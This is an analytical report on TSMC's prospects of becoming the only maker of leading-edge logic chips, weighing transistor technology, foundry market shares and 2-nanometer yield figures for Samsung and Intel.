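# Prospects of TSMC becoming the sole supplier of leading-edge logic chips

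## What leading-edge logic is and what "sole supplier" can mean

Leading-edge logic chips are processors made with the newest manufacturing process in commercial production. Three companies make them: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Around the end of 2025, all three began volume production in what the industry calls the 2-nanometer class, which uses a new transistor design. According to the research group Epoch AI, TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence, mainly in Taiwan. Samsung's contract chipmaking business is much smaller, and Intel is using its newest process first for its own products. If Samsung and Intel both stopped making leading-edge chips, every company that builds large AI systems, and every government that wants a say over those systems, would depend on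 one manufacturer.

### Chips, wafers, nodes and foundries

Logic chips perform computations, whereas memory chips store data. Both start from a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory (a "fab") builds many copies of a chip before cutting them apart. A modern processor holds billions of transistors, which are switches that control whether current flows through a channel between two terminals, the source and the drain. A voltage on the gate, an electrode next to the channel, turns the current on or off. Smaller transistors generally use less energy per operation, and more of them fit in the same area.

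Each generation of manufacturing process is called a node, and node names are no longer measurements. *The Last Silicon Transistor* (Ye, Ernst and Khare, 2019) described the "7-nanometer" name as a leftover without a clear physical meaning. TSMC's N2, Samsung's SF2 and Intel's 18A (the A is for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometer) are therefore labels. Intel's name implies a smaller size than TSMC's, 1.8 nanometers rather than 2, but this is no evidence that Intel's process is ahead.

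A foundry makes chips that other companies have designed. TSMC does only this, and according to its annual report it manufactured 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. Making chips for outside customers is called merchant production, while captive production, traditionally Intel's business, is making chips for the company's own products. Samsung does both, since it makes phone processors that it designs for itself and also runs a foundry.

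Changing foundries is slow. As IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains, a chip designer works from a process design kit, a package of rules and data that the fab supplies for one process. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. A second source is a manufacturer already qualified to make the buyer's product, so another capable manufacturer can become one only after the buyer pays to redo much of the design work.

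### Why AI accelerators need new nodes

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. One such chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI, and the largest data centers run many thousands of them. Power is therefore a large part of the cost and often limits how much computing a site can hold. By TSMC's own comparison, N2P, an improved version of N2, uses 36% less power than its N3E process at the same speed, or runs 18% faster at the same power, with 1.2 times the logic density. Buyers are paying for improvements like these. *AI Chips*, a 2020 paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, made the classic argument that the energy bill of older, slower transistors soon makes frontier AI unaffordable.

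Accelerators have tended to be made one node behind the newest. Defects in a new process affect large chips most, which is a reason to make small phone chips on it first. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* found the industry converging in 2026 on TSMC's 3-nanometer family, N3, which Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium3 all use. AMD has moved to the newer node sooner. TrendForce's *AMD Unveils MI455X Targeting Nvidia Rubin; TSMC 2nm, CoWoS-L Demand Seen Rising* (2026) reported that AMD's MI455X accelerator combines 2-nanometer and 3-nanometer parts.

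N3 also brought in more of TSMC's wafer revenue than N2 in the third quarter of 2026, 33% compared with 8%, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Today's AI chips are made largely on N3, so a contest over 2-nanometer production is mostly a contest over the AI chips of the next few years.

### From FinFET to gate-all-around

The move to a new transistor design is the reason to ask about Samsung and Intel now. Companies that are behind could catch up during the change, but any chipmaker, including TSMC, could also fail at it.

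In the original flat transistor, the gate lay on top of the channel. Removing the gate's voltage was supposed to stop current from flowing through the channel. But as manufacturers shortened the channel, the drain came closer to the source, and the drain's voltage began to let charge leak through beneath the region the gate controlled. As Ye and colleagues put it, the transistor never turned off completely, which wasted power and produced heat.

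The cure was to make the channel thinner and put the gate on more sides of it. In 2011 Intel introduced the FinFET commercially. Its channel stands on edge as a thin fin of silicon, and the gate drapes over the fin on three sides. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *New structure transistors for advanced technology node CMOS ICs*, give the relation behind this step. It concerns a length λ, roughly the distance over which the drain's field can disturb the channel:

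λ = √( (εs / εi) × (ts × ti) / n )

Here ts is the thickness of the silicon channel, and ti is the thickness of the insulator between channel and gate. The two ε terms are constants of those materials, and n is the number of sides from which the gate acts. For the switch to work properly, λ should be less than a quarter of the gate's length. FinFET gates can be as short as about 14 nanometers, which requires a λ below 3.5 nanometers. A 10-nanometer gate requires a λ below 2.5 nanometers. To shorten λ, engineers can thin the silicon, thin the insulator or raise n. Going from three sides to four shortens λ by only about 13% if nothing else changes.

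The fin's geometry also became a problem, as Julien Ryckaert of the Belgian research institute imec described in Electronic Design's *The Transistor Enters the Nanosheet Era*. A fin is anchored in the wafer and its sides are never perfectly straight, so some current leaks at its base. Chipmakers had also been saving area by using fewer, taller fins per transistor, but replacing two 50-nanometer fins with one would require a fin 100 nanometers tall. Such a fin is very hard to manufacture, and its extra capacitance and resistance would cancel the gain.

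Gate-all-around (GAA) transistors solve this problem by dividing the fin into a stack of slabs, called nanosheets, and wrapping the gate around each one. Intel calls its version RibbonFET.

Nanosheets also restore designers' freedom to vary a transistor's width, which they lost with fins because a transistor must have a whole number of them. A wide sheet provides more current and speed, while a narrow one saves power. IBM's researchers have made sheets from 8 to 50 nanometers wide. Ryckaert expected the first commercial generations to offer little of this freedom, because varying the width is difficult in manufacturing.

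Most chipmaking steps cut down from the surface or fill up from it. Nanosheets require the fab to take material out from between layers. Mukesh and Zhang (2022), in *A Review of the Gate-All-Around Nanosheet FET Process Opportunities*, list the sequence, which in simplified form runs as follows:

1. The fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on the wafer.
2. It etches the stack into narrow strips and isolates each device from its neighbors.
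3. It lays a temporary gate across the strip as a placeholder.
4. It forms small insulating spacers at the ends of the silicon-germanium layers, then grows the source and drain.
5. It removes the temporary gate and etches away the silicon-germanium, leaving the silicon sheets hanging like bridges.
6. It coats every sheet, undersides included, with insulator and then with metal, in layers as thin as an atom.

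Zhang and colleagues report that a device IBM demonstrated in 2017 shared about 80% of its processing with a FinFET. The new steps were growing the layered stack, suppressing leakage beneath it, forming the inner spacers and releasing the sheets. The figure comes from a research device rather than a production line. A company with long FinFET experience keeps most of its know-how, but the new steps shape the channel itself, and a mistake in them can ruin the transistor.

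Ryckaert also cautioned that fin and GAA transistors have virtually equal power and performance at the dimensions where makers switch. The main problem with fins is that they stop shrinking around the 3- or 2-nanometer node. A company that had mastered fins therefore had good reason to wait, which explains why TSMC kept them for another generation when Samsung adopted GAA at its 3-nanometer node in 2022. Samsung gained practice by switching early, but that does not mean it was ahead.

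A second change, backside power delivery, is arriving at nearly the same time. Chips have carried both signals and power in the wiring above the transistors, and the new design moves the power lines to the underside of the wafer. According to TSMC, this leaves more room for signal wiring and reduces voltage loss.

### The three makers and the machines they share

Many companies once made the most advanced logic chips. Each node has cost more to develop and equip than the one before, and by 2019 Ye and colleagues listed only Intel, Samsung and TSMC as able to work at the frontier.

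TSMC, Samsung and Intel all depend on ASML, a Dutch company that is already a sole supplier in the fullest sense. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer, including the newer High-NA models, which print finer patterns than earlier EUV machines. Since ASML sells to all three companies, access to the machines does not explain the differences between the chipmakers.

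| Maker | Current node | Start of volume production | First GAA node | Backside power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | N2 | Planned for A16 |
| Samsung | SF2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 3-nanometer node (2022) | Planned for SF2Z in 2027 |
| Intel | 18A | Late 2025 | 18A | Included in 18A |

The dates for TSMC and Samsung (2026) are the companies' own. Intel (2025) announced in October that 18A was in early production in Oregon and would reach high-volume production in Arizona by the end of the year. heise online's *Manufacturing process 18A* reported the start of mass production in Arizona. The backside power entries are based on Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* and, for SF2Z, HotHardware's *Intel Plans 14A2 Node With Dual Side Power*.

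The near-identical dates don't mean much, because no common threshold defines "volume production". Samsung announced its start in half a sentence of an earnings release, without giving a customer or a quantity. The table shows that three companies are running a 2-nanometer-class process, but not how many working chips each one gets from it.

### Three meanings of "sole supplier"

Soon after N2 entered production, the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes called TSMC the "sole external supplier" in the headline of Liang's *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA*, citing poor yields at Intel and Samsung (yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work). In the same headline, the paper credited both rivals with progress at 2 nanometers. Both claims can be true because "supplier" can mean several things.

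TSMC would be the *sole producer* if no other company could make leading-edge logic, which is ASML's position in EUV machines. It would be the *sole merchant supplier* if it were the only company selling leading-edge production to outsiders, even if others made chips for themselves. It would be the *sole practical supplier for AI accelerators* if only TSMC could make large AI chips in the volume and quality buyers need, even if other foundries sold leading-edge production for other purposes.

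If Intel never won an outside customer for its 18A process, TSMC would still not be the sole producer, because Intel uses 18A for its own designs, starting with the Panther Lake processor for personal computers and the Clearwater Forest processor for servers. Anyone could still buy a finished Intel processor. But a company such as Nvidia, which needs someone to make the chips it designs, could not turn to Intel, and if Samsung also stopped making chips for outside customers, TSMC would be the sole merchant supplier. Intel's captive production would still have some value to outsiders, because it maintains a working process, trained staff and machines that Intel could make available to customers much faster than a newcomer could build its own.

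Suppose Samsung makes good phone chips at 2 nanometers but no large accelerators. If the phone chips are all for its own handsets, the production is captive and the case resembles Intel's. If Samsung also makes them for other companies, TSMC is neither the sole producer nor the sole merchant supplier, and the market looks competitive, but buyers of accelerators may be no better off. An accelerator is much larger than a phone chip, so a given density of defects spoils a greater share of them. It also needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor and stacks of fast memory into one dense unit. Success with phone chips is encouraging evidence about Samsung's process, but it does not show that the company can make enough working accelerators or package them.

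A rival two years behind TSMC is the hardest case to classify. TSMC dates its 7-, 5-, 3- and 2-nanometer processes to 2018, 2020, 2022 and late 2025, so two years is a little less than one node. Strictly speaking, such a rival makes no leading-edge chips during the gap, and TSMC is the sole producer. Yet the rival might still be a serious supplier of AI chips. Nvidia's Hopper and its successor Blackwell both use TSMC's 4-nanometer process, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Nvidia was therefore selling its best accelerators on that process well after TSMC's 3-nanometer node had entered production. IFP adds that AI companies have kept earlier generations of chips in use for frontier training for roughly four years.

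The four-year figure calls for some caution because it describes chips that companies already own, and running an old chip costs little compared with buying a new one that is already a generation behind. The move to N3 in 2026 and AMD's move to N2 also suggest that accelerators are following the newest node more closely than before. Even so, a rival one node behind with good yields and plenty of capacity could matter more to AI buyers than a rival at the newest node with neither.

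The three senses therefore cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. A sole producer is necessarily also the sole merchant supplier of leading-edge chips. But TSMC could be the only practical source of accelerators while Samsung and Intel both make 2-nanometer chips, and it could lose that position to a rival that never reaches the newest node.

| Sense | What would count for it | What would count against it |
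|---|---|---|
| Sole producer | Samsung and Intel both abandon their next node, or fail to ship products on it | Either one ships products in volume on a node comparable to TSMC's newest, even if only its own |
| Sole merchant supplier | The rivals' newest lines carry only their own products; outside customers cancel or move to TSMC | An outside customer sells large numbers of chips from a rival's newest node |
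| Sole practical supplier for AI accelerators | Buyers short of TSMC capacity wait for it rather than order elsewhere | Data centers run large accelerators from a rival's fabs in quantity, or a buyer has one product made at two foundries |

According to the companies' own statements, TSMC is not the sole producer in late 2026. The two other senses are harder to settle, partly because some of the evidence is much stronger than the rest. A chip project usually begins with an agreement. It then passes through tape-out, when the designer hands over the finished design, and risk production, when the fab makes early chips before the process is fully qualified and the customer carries part of the risk. Volume production comes last, and a project can stall at any point before it. For example, Samsung signed Tesla as a customer for its AI6 chip in July 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps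 examined* puts volume production toward late 2027. The contract shows that a large buyer thought Samsung worth a bet, but Samsung won't have shown that it can deliver until Tesla has the chips.

Buyers' behavior during a shortage, such as the current one, may be the best evidence of whether they see other suppliers as substitutes for TSMC. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that demand still far exceeded supply and that nearly all AI vendors were working with TSMC, as 郑 reported. If buyers keep waiting for TSMC while Samsung and Intel have leading-edge capacity to sell, they probably do not regard that capacity as a substitute. But some buyers may be waiting only because redesigning a chip for another supplier takes a year or more, so a few quarters of waiting would be weaker evidence than several years.

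## What market shares show

TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Samsung came second with 5.9%, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%. TrendForce has not yet published its third-quarter figures, but they should appear soon, since it released the previous year's on December 12 (TrendForce, 2025). A rival count, Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*, gives TSMC 75%, Samsung 6.4% and SMIC 5% for the third quarter.

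These figures cover the whole foundry business, most of which is not leading-edge. They are good evidence that TSMC dominates contract chipmaking, but much weaker evidence about whether Samsung and Intel can compete at 2 nanometers.

### Two counts of the same market

The table shows the two series side by side. TrendForce's figures for the end of 2025 come from Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

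| Quarter | TSMC, TrendForce | TSMC, Counterpoint | Samsung, TrendForce | Samsung, Counterpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 71% | 72% | 6.8% | 7% |
| Q4 2025 | 70.4% | 72% | 7.1% | 7% |
| Q2 2026 | 72.5% | 73% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Q3 2026 | Not yet published | 75% | Not yet published | 6.4% |

TrendForce and Counterpoint both measure revenue rather than wafers or chips. Dividing TSMC's second-quarter revenue of $40.2 billion by either firm's figure for its share gives a total market of about $55 billion, so their estimates differ mainly on Samsung. TrendForce puts Samsung's foundry revenue for the quarter at $3.26 billion, while Counterpoint's percentage implies about $3.8 billion.

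The most likely reason is Samsung's foundry work for its own businesses. Counterpoint Research's Samsung figure includes foundry services for Samsung's own logic chip business, according to a footnote to its 2025 tables. TrendForce doesn't define its figure in its release, but the figure cannot cover only sales to outside customers, because Evertiq lists the logic dies for Samsung's own HBM4, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, among the sources of Samsung's revenue. Samsung's share of sales to outside customers is therefore probably lower than either firm's figure.

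Samsung's share has roughly halved in two years. It was 11.5% in the second quarter of 2024 and 9.3% in the third, according to TrendForce data reported by the Taipei Times (2024). Samsung's foundry revenue is about the same now as it was then, roughly $3.3 billion a quarter. Its share fell because the combined revenue of the ten largest foundries grew from $34.9 billion to $53.5 billion. Flat revenue is still a poor result when prices are rising. TrendForce noted price increases at Samsung's 5- and 4-nanometer and newer nodes in the second quarter of 2026, yet Samsung's revenue grew by only 1.8%.

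### The concentration index

Economists and competition authorities often summarize a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. It approaches zero in a market of many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 in a monopoly. TrendForce's three largest shares give:

72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² = 5,256 + 35 + 29 ≈ 5,320

This is a lower bound because every other foundry adds to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, though the next seven on TrendForce's list add only about 33 points between them. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, while their 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. The foundry market is at more than twice the 2010 threshold.

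TSMC's own share accounts for 99% of the index, so the index reflects little else. Samsung contributes 35 points. If Samsung closed its foundry and TSMC won all the business, the index would rise to about 6,180. If Samsung's customers moved to many small foundries instead, the index would fall slightly, even though only two of the three makers of leading-edge chips would remain. Regulators use the index to screen mergers between firms that sell similar things, but most foundries don't sell anything a designer of AI accelerators could use.

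### Old nodes in, Intel out

Foundry revenue includes sales from every process still in production. TrendForce attributes recent growth at the smaller foundries largely to products such as power-management chips, display drivers and simple flash memory, which don't need the newest processes. A foundry can gain share this way without coming closer to competing with TSMC's N2 process.

Intel is missing from TrendForce's top ten because it mostly makes chips for itself. When it sells Panther Lake processors made on its 18A process, it books processor sales, and foundry revenue does not change. TSMC's share could therefore stay at 75% even if Intel had the best process in the world, as long as Intel used it only for its own chips.

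Some analysts use a wider definition, "Foundry 2.0". Counterpoint Research's *Global Foundry 2.0 Revenue Rises 23% YoY in Q1 2026* (2026) defines it to include, as well as foundries, chipmakers that manufacture their own non-memory designs, packaging and testing companies, and suppliers of photomasks, the stencils used in lithography. TSMC's revenue of about $36 billion was 42% of this $86 billion market in the first quarter of 2026. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, forecast a 44% share for the year using IDC's version of the definition. The wider definition includes Intel, but also companies such as STMicroelectronics, whose car and power chips are not leading-edge. It therefore lowers TSMC's share from three quarters to less than half without any change in which companies can make a 2-nanometer chip.

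### TSMC's revenue by node

TSMC's reported breakdown of its wafer revenue by process is more useful. The second-quarter figures below are from TSMC (2026) and the third-quarter figures are from 郑. The last column is each third-quarter percentage multiplied by TSMC's total revenue of $46.7 billion.

| Process family | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Upper limit for Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-nanometer | 3% | 8% | $3.7 billion |
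| 3-nanometer | 30% | 33% | $15.4 billion |
| 5-nanometer | 33% | 28% | $13.1 billion |
| 7-nanometer | 11% | 10% | $4.7 billion |
| Older | 23% | 21% | $9.8 billion |

The dollar figures are upper limits because some of TSMC's revenue doesn't come from wafers. Finance chief Wendell Huang said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025 and would reach the low teens in 2026. Subtracting 13% for packaging lowers the 2-nanometer figure to about $3.3 billion.

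TSMC's newest process, N2, earned roughly as much in July to September as Samsung's entire foundry business earns in a quarter, old nodes included. Counterpoint's market shares imply that Samsung's foundry business earned about $4.0 billion in those three months, so N2 brought in between 80% and 95% of Samsung's total. TrendForce's figure for Samsung is a closer match at $3.26 billion, but it covers April to June, when N2 earned TSMC at most $1.2 billion, well under half as much.

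N2's revenue therefore about tripled in three months. TSMC had announced volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, but according to TrendForce the process first contributed revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A new node can take half a year after a chipmaker's announcement to start contributing revenue.

### Estimating shares at 3 nanometers and below

The same figures give a rough minimum for TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 3 nanometers and below. Its 2- and 3-nanometer families made up 41% of wafer revenue in the third quarter, or about $16.7 billion after the deduction for packaging. Assuming no other foundry sold comparable chips, TSMC's share would be 81% even if all of Samsung's $4.0 billion came from these nodes.

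The real share must be higher, because Samsung earns much of its revenue from older processes. Counterpoint Research named demand for Samsung's 4- and 5-nanometer processes as a key driver of Samsung's growth in the second quarter. If half of Samsung's foundry revenue came from 3 nanometers and below, TSMC's share would be 89%. If a quarter did, it would be 94%. A share of about 90% or more seems reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about Samsung's revenue mix and excludes the chips Intel makes for itself.

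For the 2-nanometer class alone, the method is of little use. Comparing TSMC's $3.3 billion with all of Samsung's $4.0 billion shows only that TSMC's share is at least 45%.

Early shares at a new node also depend heavily on when a few products launch. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted that Intel's Panther Lake and Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone processor both reached the market in the first quarter of 2026, while the first device with a TSMC 2-nanometer chip was not due until the third. For a few months, TSMC would have had no share of the 2-nanometer-class products on sale. Intel and Samsung were each launching a chip of their own, while TSMC was preparing much larger volumes for its customers, so the gap was not evidence that TSMC had fallen behind. Zeng mentions that Samsung was also making 2-nanometer cryptocurrency mining chips, so some of its output was for outside customers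 even then, and TSMC was not strictly the sole merchant supplier.

### Who makes the AI accelerators

Foundry market shares don't separate AI accelerators from other chips. 郑 reported that TSMC's "high-performance computing" category accounted for 68% of its revenue in the third quarter, but that category also includes ordinary server and networking processors. A list of the main products is more informative.

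| Company | Accelerator | Maker and process |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell | TSMC, 4-nanometer |
| Nvidia | Rubin | TSMC, 3-nanometer |
| Google | TPU (2026 generation) | TSMC, 3-nanometer |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | TSMC, 3-nanometer |
| AMD | MI455X | TSMC, 2- and 3-nanometer |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | TSMC, 3-nanometer |
| Nvidia | Groq 3 LPU | Samsung |

TSMC makes the flagship accelerator of all five companies. North American customers supplied 79% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, which describes Nvidia, AMD and Google as highly dependent on TSMC. Of the three meanings of "sole supplier", today's production comes closest to meeting "sole practical supplier for AI accelerators".

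The exception in the last row matters because the buyer is Nvidia. Zeng lists the Groq 3 LPU, a processor for running trained models, among the orders Samsung has secured. Nvidia is evidently willing to use a second foundry for at least one AI product. But it has not moved its main product line to Samsung, and an order for a different chip doesn't make Samsung a second source for Rubin.

The list also shows why "3 nanometers and below" is an awkward boundary for AI. TSMC counts its 4-nanometer process as part of the 5-nanometer family, so the estimate of leading-edge share above excludes its revenue from Blackwell. The estimate would also exclude any accelerator orders a rival won one node behind.

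### Shares record old decisions

In January 2026 an analyst asked TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, whether Intel might take Nvidia and Apple orders from TSMC. Wei replied that customers need two or three years to design a product that makes full use of an advanced process, and another one to two years after the product is approved to reach high volume. Wei has an interest in stressing this delay because it protects TSMC. But if his estimate is roughly right, TSMC's 2026 revenue reflects foundry choices that customers made two to five years earlier.

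Few of those choices are evidence about gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC first used in N2. About 92% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter came from older kinds of transistor. Market shares mostly reflect TSMC's success with FinFETs. They would look much the same today whether Samsung's and Intel's 2-nanometer processes were good or bad.

The delay can hide both gains and losses by TSMC's rivals. If Nvidia chose Intel to make a major accelerator, TSMC's share could keep rising for two years or more before the first of those chips produced any revenue. Samsung's share might decline only gradually if it stopped winning new designs, because its foundry would keep making chips from the old ones.

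Samsung's capacity plans are a discouraging sign for its future market share. DIGITIMES's *三星11萬片晶圓代工預定產能轉往DRAM 先進製程產能集中台積電態勢加劇* (2026) found that Samsung had switched about 110,000 wafers a month of planned foundry capacity to DRAM, the main working memory of computers, because AI has made memory so profitable. That leaves its plant in Taylor, Texas, as its only new foundry capacity through 2030. Some of the lost capacity may not have been meant for leading-edge chips, but Samsung will struggle to gain share in a growing market if it hardly expands, however good its process becomes.

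Tight capacity also makes it harder to tell why buyers are willing to wait for TSMC. The major foundries were generally running at more than 90% of capacity in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES. Some companies in TSMC's queue may regard Samsung as an acceptable substitute but find that it has little capacity to sell them. Counterpoint Research expects the shortage to push some orders to Samsung and Intel, possibly including a future Apple processor made on Intel's 18A-P process. A rival could therefore gain share just because it has capacity when TSMC has none.

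## What yields show

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is more current evidence than market share because it reflects how well a process runs now. Reported yields at both of TSMC's rivals rose in 2026, to nearly 60% at Samsung and 70% at Intel. Those yields are high enough to sell phone and laptop chips but probably too low for the largest AI chips, unless designers build in spare circuits or split the chip into smaller pieces. Neither figure is very reliable, because Samsung's comes from unnamed sources and Intel has not explained what its figure measures. TSMC has not published a yield figure.

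### Why large chips fail more often

A stray particle or a flaw in a single layer can ruin a chip. The simplest yield model assumes that such defects land on the wafer at random and independently of one another. If D is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimeter (the defect density) and A is the chip's area, the chip catches A × D defects on average. The Poisson distribution then gives the chance that it catches none:

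Y = exp(−A × D)

Yield falls quickly as chips get larger. Suppose 70% of 1 cm² chips work. A 2 cm² chip covers two such squares and works only if both are free of defects, so its yield is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. An 8 cm² chip needs eight defect-free squares, so its yield is 0.7⁸, or about 6%.

An 8 cm² chip is close to the largest a fab can print in one piece. *CATCH* (2025), a study of chip costs, gives the standard exposure field of a lithography machine as 33 by 26 millimeters, or 8.58 cm², and uses an 8 cm² processor as its test case.

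The Poisson model is too harsh on large chips, because real defects tend to cluster. When three defects fall on the same chip, they spoil one chip rather than three. Engineers often use the negative binomial model instead, which *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) prefers for this reason:

Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering, and as α grows the formula approaches the Poisson result. For a 7-nanometer process, *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) gives example values of 0.09 for defect density and 10 for α. With those values, 91% of 1 cm² chips and 50% of 8 cm² chips would work.

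The table applies both models to three processes. The α of 2 in the last column is an illustrative value for strong clustering.

| Yield of 1 cm² chips | Defects per cm² (Poisson) | 8 cm² chips, random defects | 8 cm² chips, α = 10 | 8 cm² chips, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 43% | 44% | 49% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 6% | 8% | 15% |
| 55% | 0.60 | 0.8% | 2% | 7% |

The first and last processes in the table would both be usable for phone chips, since the worse one still produces more than half as many working chips per wafer as the better one. For a large accelerator without spare circuits, the worse process is close to useless under every assumption in the table.

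### Spare circuits and chiplets

Designers of large chips improve on yields like these by planning for defects. An accelerator repeats the same small computing unit many times, so its designer can include more units than the product needs and switch off the faulty ones. The hardware site TechPowerUp points out that chipmakers also sell partly working chips as cheaper models.

Suppose spare units can make up for any defect in three quarters of an 8 cm² chip. Only the remaining 2 cm² must then be free of defects, and the three yields in the last table become 81%, 49% and 30%. A good process still yields far more usable chips than a poor one, but even the poor one can now make a viable product. Designs vary in how much of the chip they can repair, which is one reason nobody can work out an accelerator's yield from a phone chip's yield alone.

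The other remedy is to divide the design into chiplets, smaller chips that work together in one package. If the fab makes eight 1 cm² chiplets instead of one 8 cm² chip, it can test each one and discard only the bad ones. At a 70% yield per chiplet, 70% of the silicon ends up in products, compared with 6% for the single chip. Without testing, the chance that all eight chiplets in a package worked would be the same 6%.

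Chiplets have drawbacks, because the links between them take up area and power, and assembly can fail. Assembly losses can be small, though. According to the headline of Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, TSMC's main packaging technology for AI chips has yields above 98%. Chiplets therefore help a foundry with a mediocre process, provided that someone can package them. But even two halves of 4 cm² each would yield only 24% on the 70% process, so a modest split is not enough by itself.

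### What the latest figures measure

Samsung's 2-nanometer yield is close to 60%, according to industry insiders cited by the Korean outlet ChosunBiz on September 28, 2026 (鲍, *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*). In August, Tom's Hardware gave a reported figure of about 55%, below what Samsung needs to run its advanced nodes at a profit. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told a conference in Austin on November 18 that 18A yield was "now at 70%" (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). TSMC has called N2's yield good without giving a number.

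All three figures are ambiguous about the type of yield. *Functional* yield is the share of chips that pass basic electrical and logical tests. *Parametric* yield is stricter, because the chips must also reach their targets for speed and power. 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70%* (2026) noted that Tan did not say whether he meant functional yield, parametric yield or the share of chips Intel can sell, and that the industry usually takes an unlabelled figure to be functional.

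| | Samsung SF2 | Intel 18A | TSMC N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest figure | Close to 60% | 70% | None |
| Who gave it | Unnamed insiders | Chief executive | The company, in words only |
| Which chip | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Which measure | Probably functional | Not stated | Not stated |

Samsung's figure is probably for functional yield, because its engineers were still working on parametric problems. Alongside the figure, ChosunBiz reported that with yields more stable, they had turned to keeping power and heat within an acceptable range once chips are inside customers' products. In some tests outside Korea, Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone processor used more power than Qualcomm's latest chip on the same tasks. The comparison reflects the two companies' designs as well as the process, so it doesn't prove that SF2 caused the difference.

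Average yield also depends on which chips a foundry makes. In *Samsung Reaches Meaningful Progress With Its 2nm GAA Process With 60% Yields*, Sohail relayed a Korea Economic Daily report that put Samsung's overall yield at 60% but the Exynos 2600's below 50%. Much of the improvement came from orders for bitcoin mining chips, which are usually small and simple. On a process where half of all 1 cm² chips work, chips a quarter of that size would yield 84%. Samsung could therefore raise its average yield by making more mining chips, even if its defect rate stayed the same.

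Tan's 70% is better evidence than Samsung's figure in one respect, because a named executive who answers to shareholders gave it in public. But it is hard to reconcile with other numbers for 18A. If it means that 70% of chips of about 1 cm² work, the defect density is 0.36 defects per cm². Intel was already quoting 0.4 before 18A entered production, so the process would hardly have improved. TechSpot (2026) reported that in July 2026 the research firm BlueFin judged 18A had probably reached the lower end of the 0.1 to 0.2 range typical of mature processes. At 0.1, about 90% of 1 cm² chips would work. TechNews' *AMD 也下單？傳英特爾 18A 良率升、贏多筆設計訂單* (2026) relayed a figure of 85% the same month, which it traced through another website and two social media users to research from the investment bank KeyBanc.

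Tan had no obvious reason to quote a lower number than analysts had given four months earlier. Either the analysts were too optimistic, or the 70% is a stricter measure than theirs or refers to a larger chip. If BlueFin was right about the defects and Tan was counting only 1 cm² chips that met all their targets, nearly a quarter of Intel's working chips missed their speed or power targets. These explanations lead to very different conclusions about 18A, and Intel could show which is correct by publishing a defect density and a parametric yield.

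Intel has been more open about the rate of improvement. In Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*, the company said that yields on a new process improve by an industry average of about 7% a month and that 18A, after erratic progress, was now on a predictable path. In May 2026 Tan gave a rate of 7% to 8% a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). This almost certainly does not mean percentage points, because seven points a month would add 84 points in a year, more than the entire 70% yield. If it means 7% more good chips each month, a yield of 70% in November 2026 implies about 31% a year earlier, when Intel was starting volume production of Panther Lake. This rough estimate fits Intel's admission, in Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026), that yields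 would reach industry-standard levels only in 2027.

In the same article, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said that "some wafers are yielding a lot less and some are yielding a lot more". Such variation makes it hard to promise deliveries to a customer, but for large chips it is less damaging than a uniform process with the same average yield on small chips. If half of the wafers yield 90% on 1 cm² chips and the other half 50%, the average is 70%. On 8 cm² chips, those wafers would average about 22%, because the better half can still make them, while wafers that all yielded 70% on 1 cm² chips would yield about 6%.

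Both rivals' yield figures also describe versions of their processes that most outside customers will not use. Intel's first outside customer signed up for 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production in June 2026, according to Rojas. Samsung is promoting its second-generation process, SF2P, for demanding chips such as Tesla's AI6, as SamMobile (2026) reported. Engineers should be able to apply much of what they learn on one version to the next, but the newer versions' yields could still differ from these figures.

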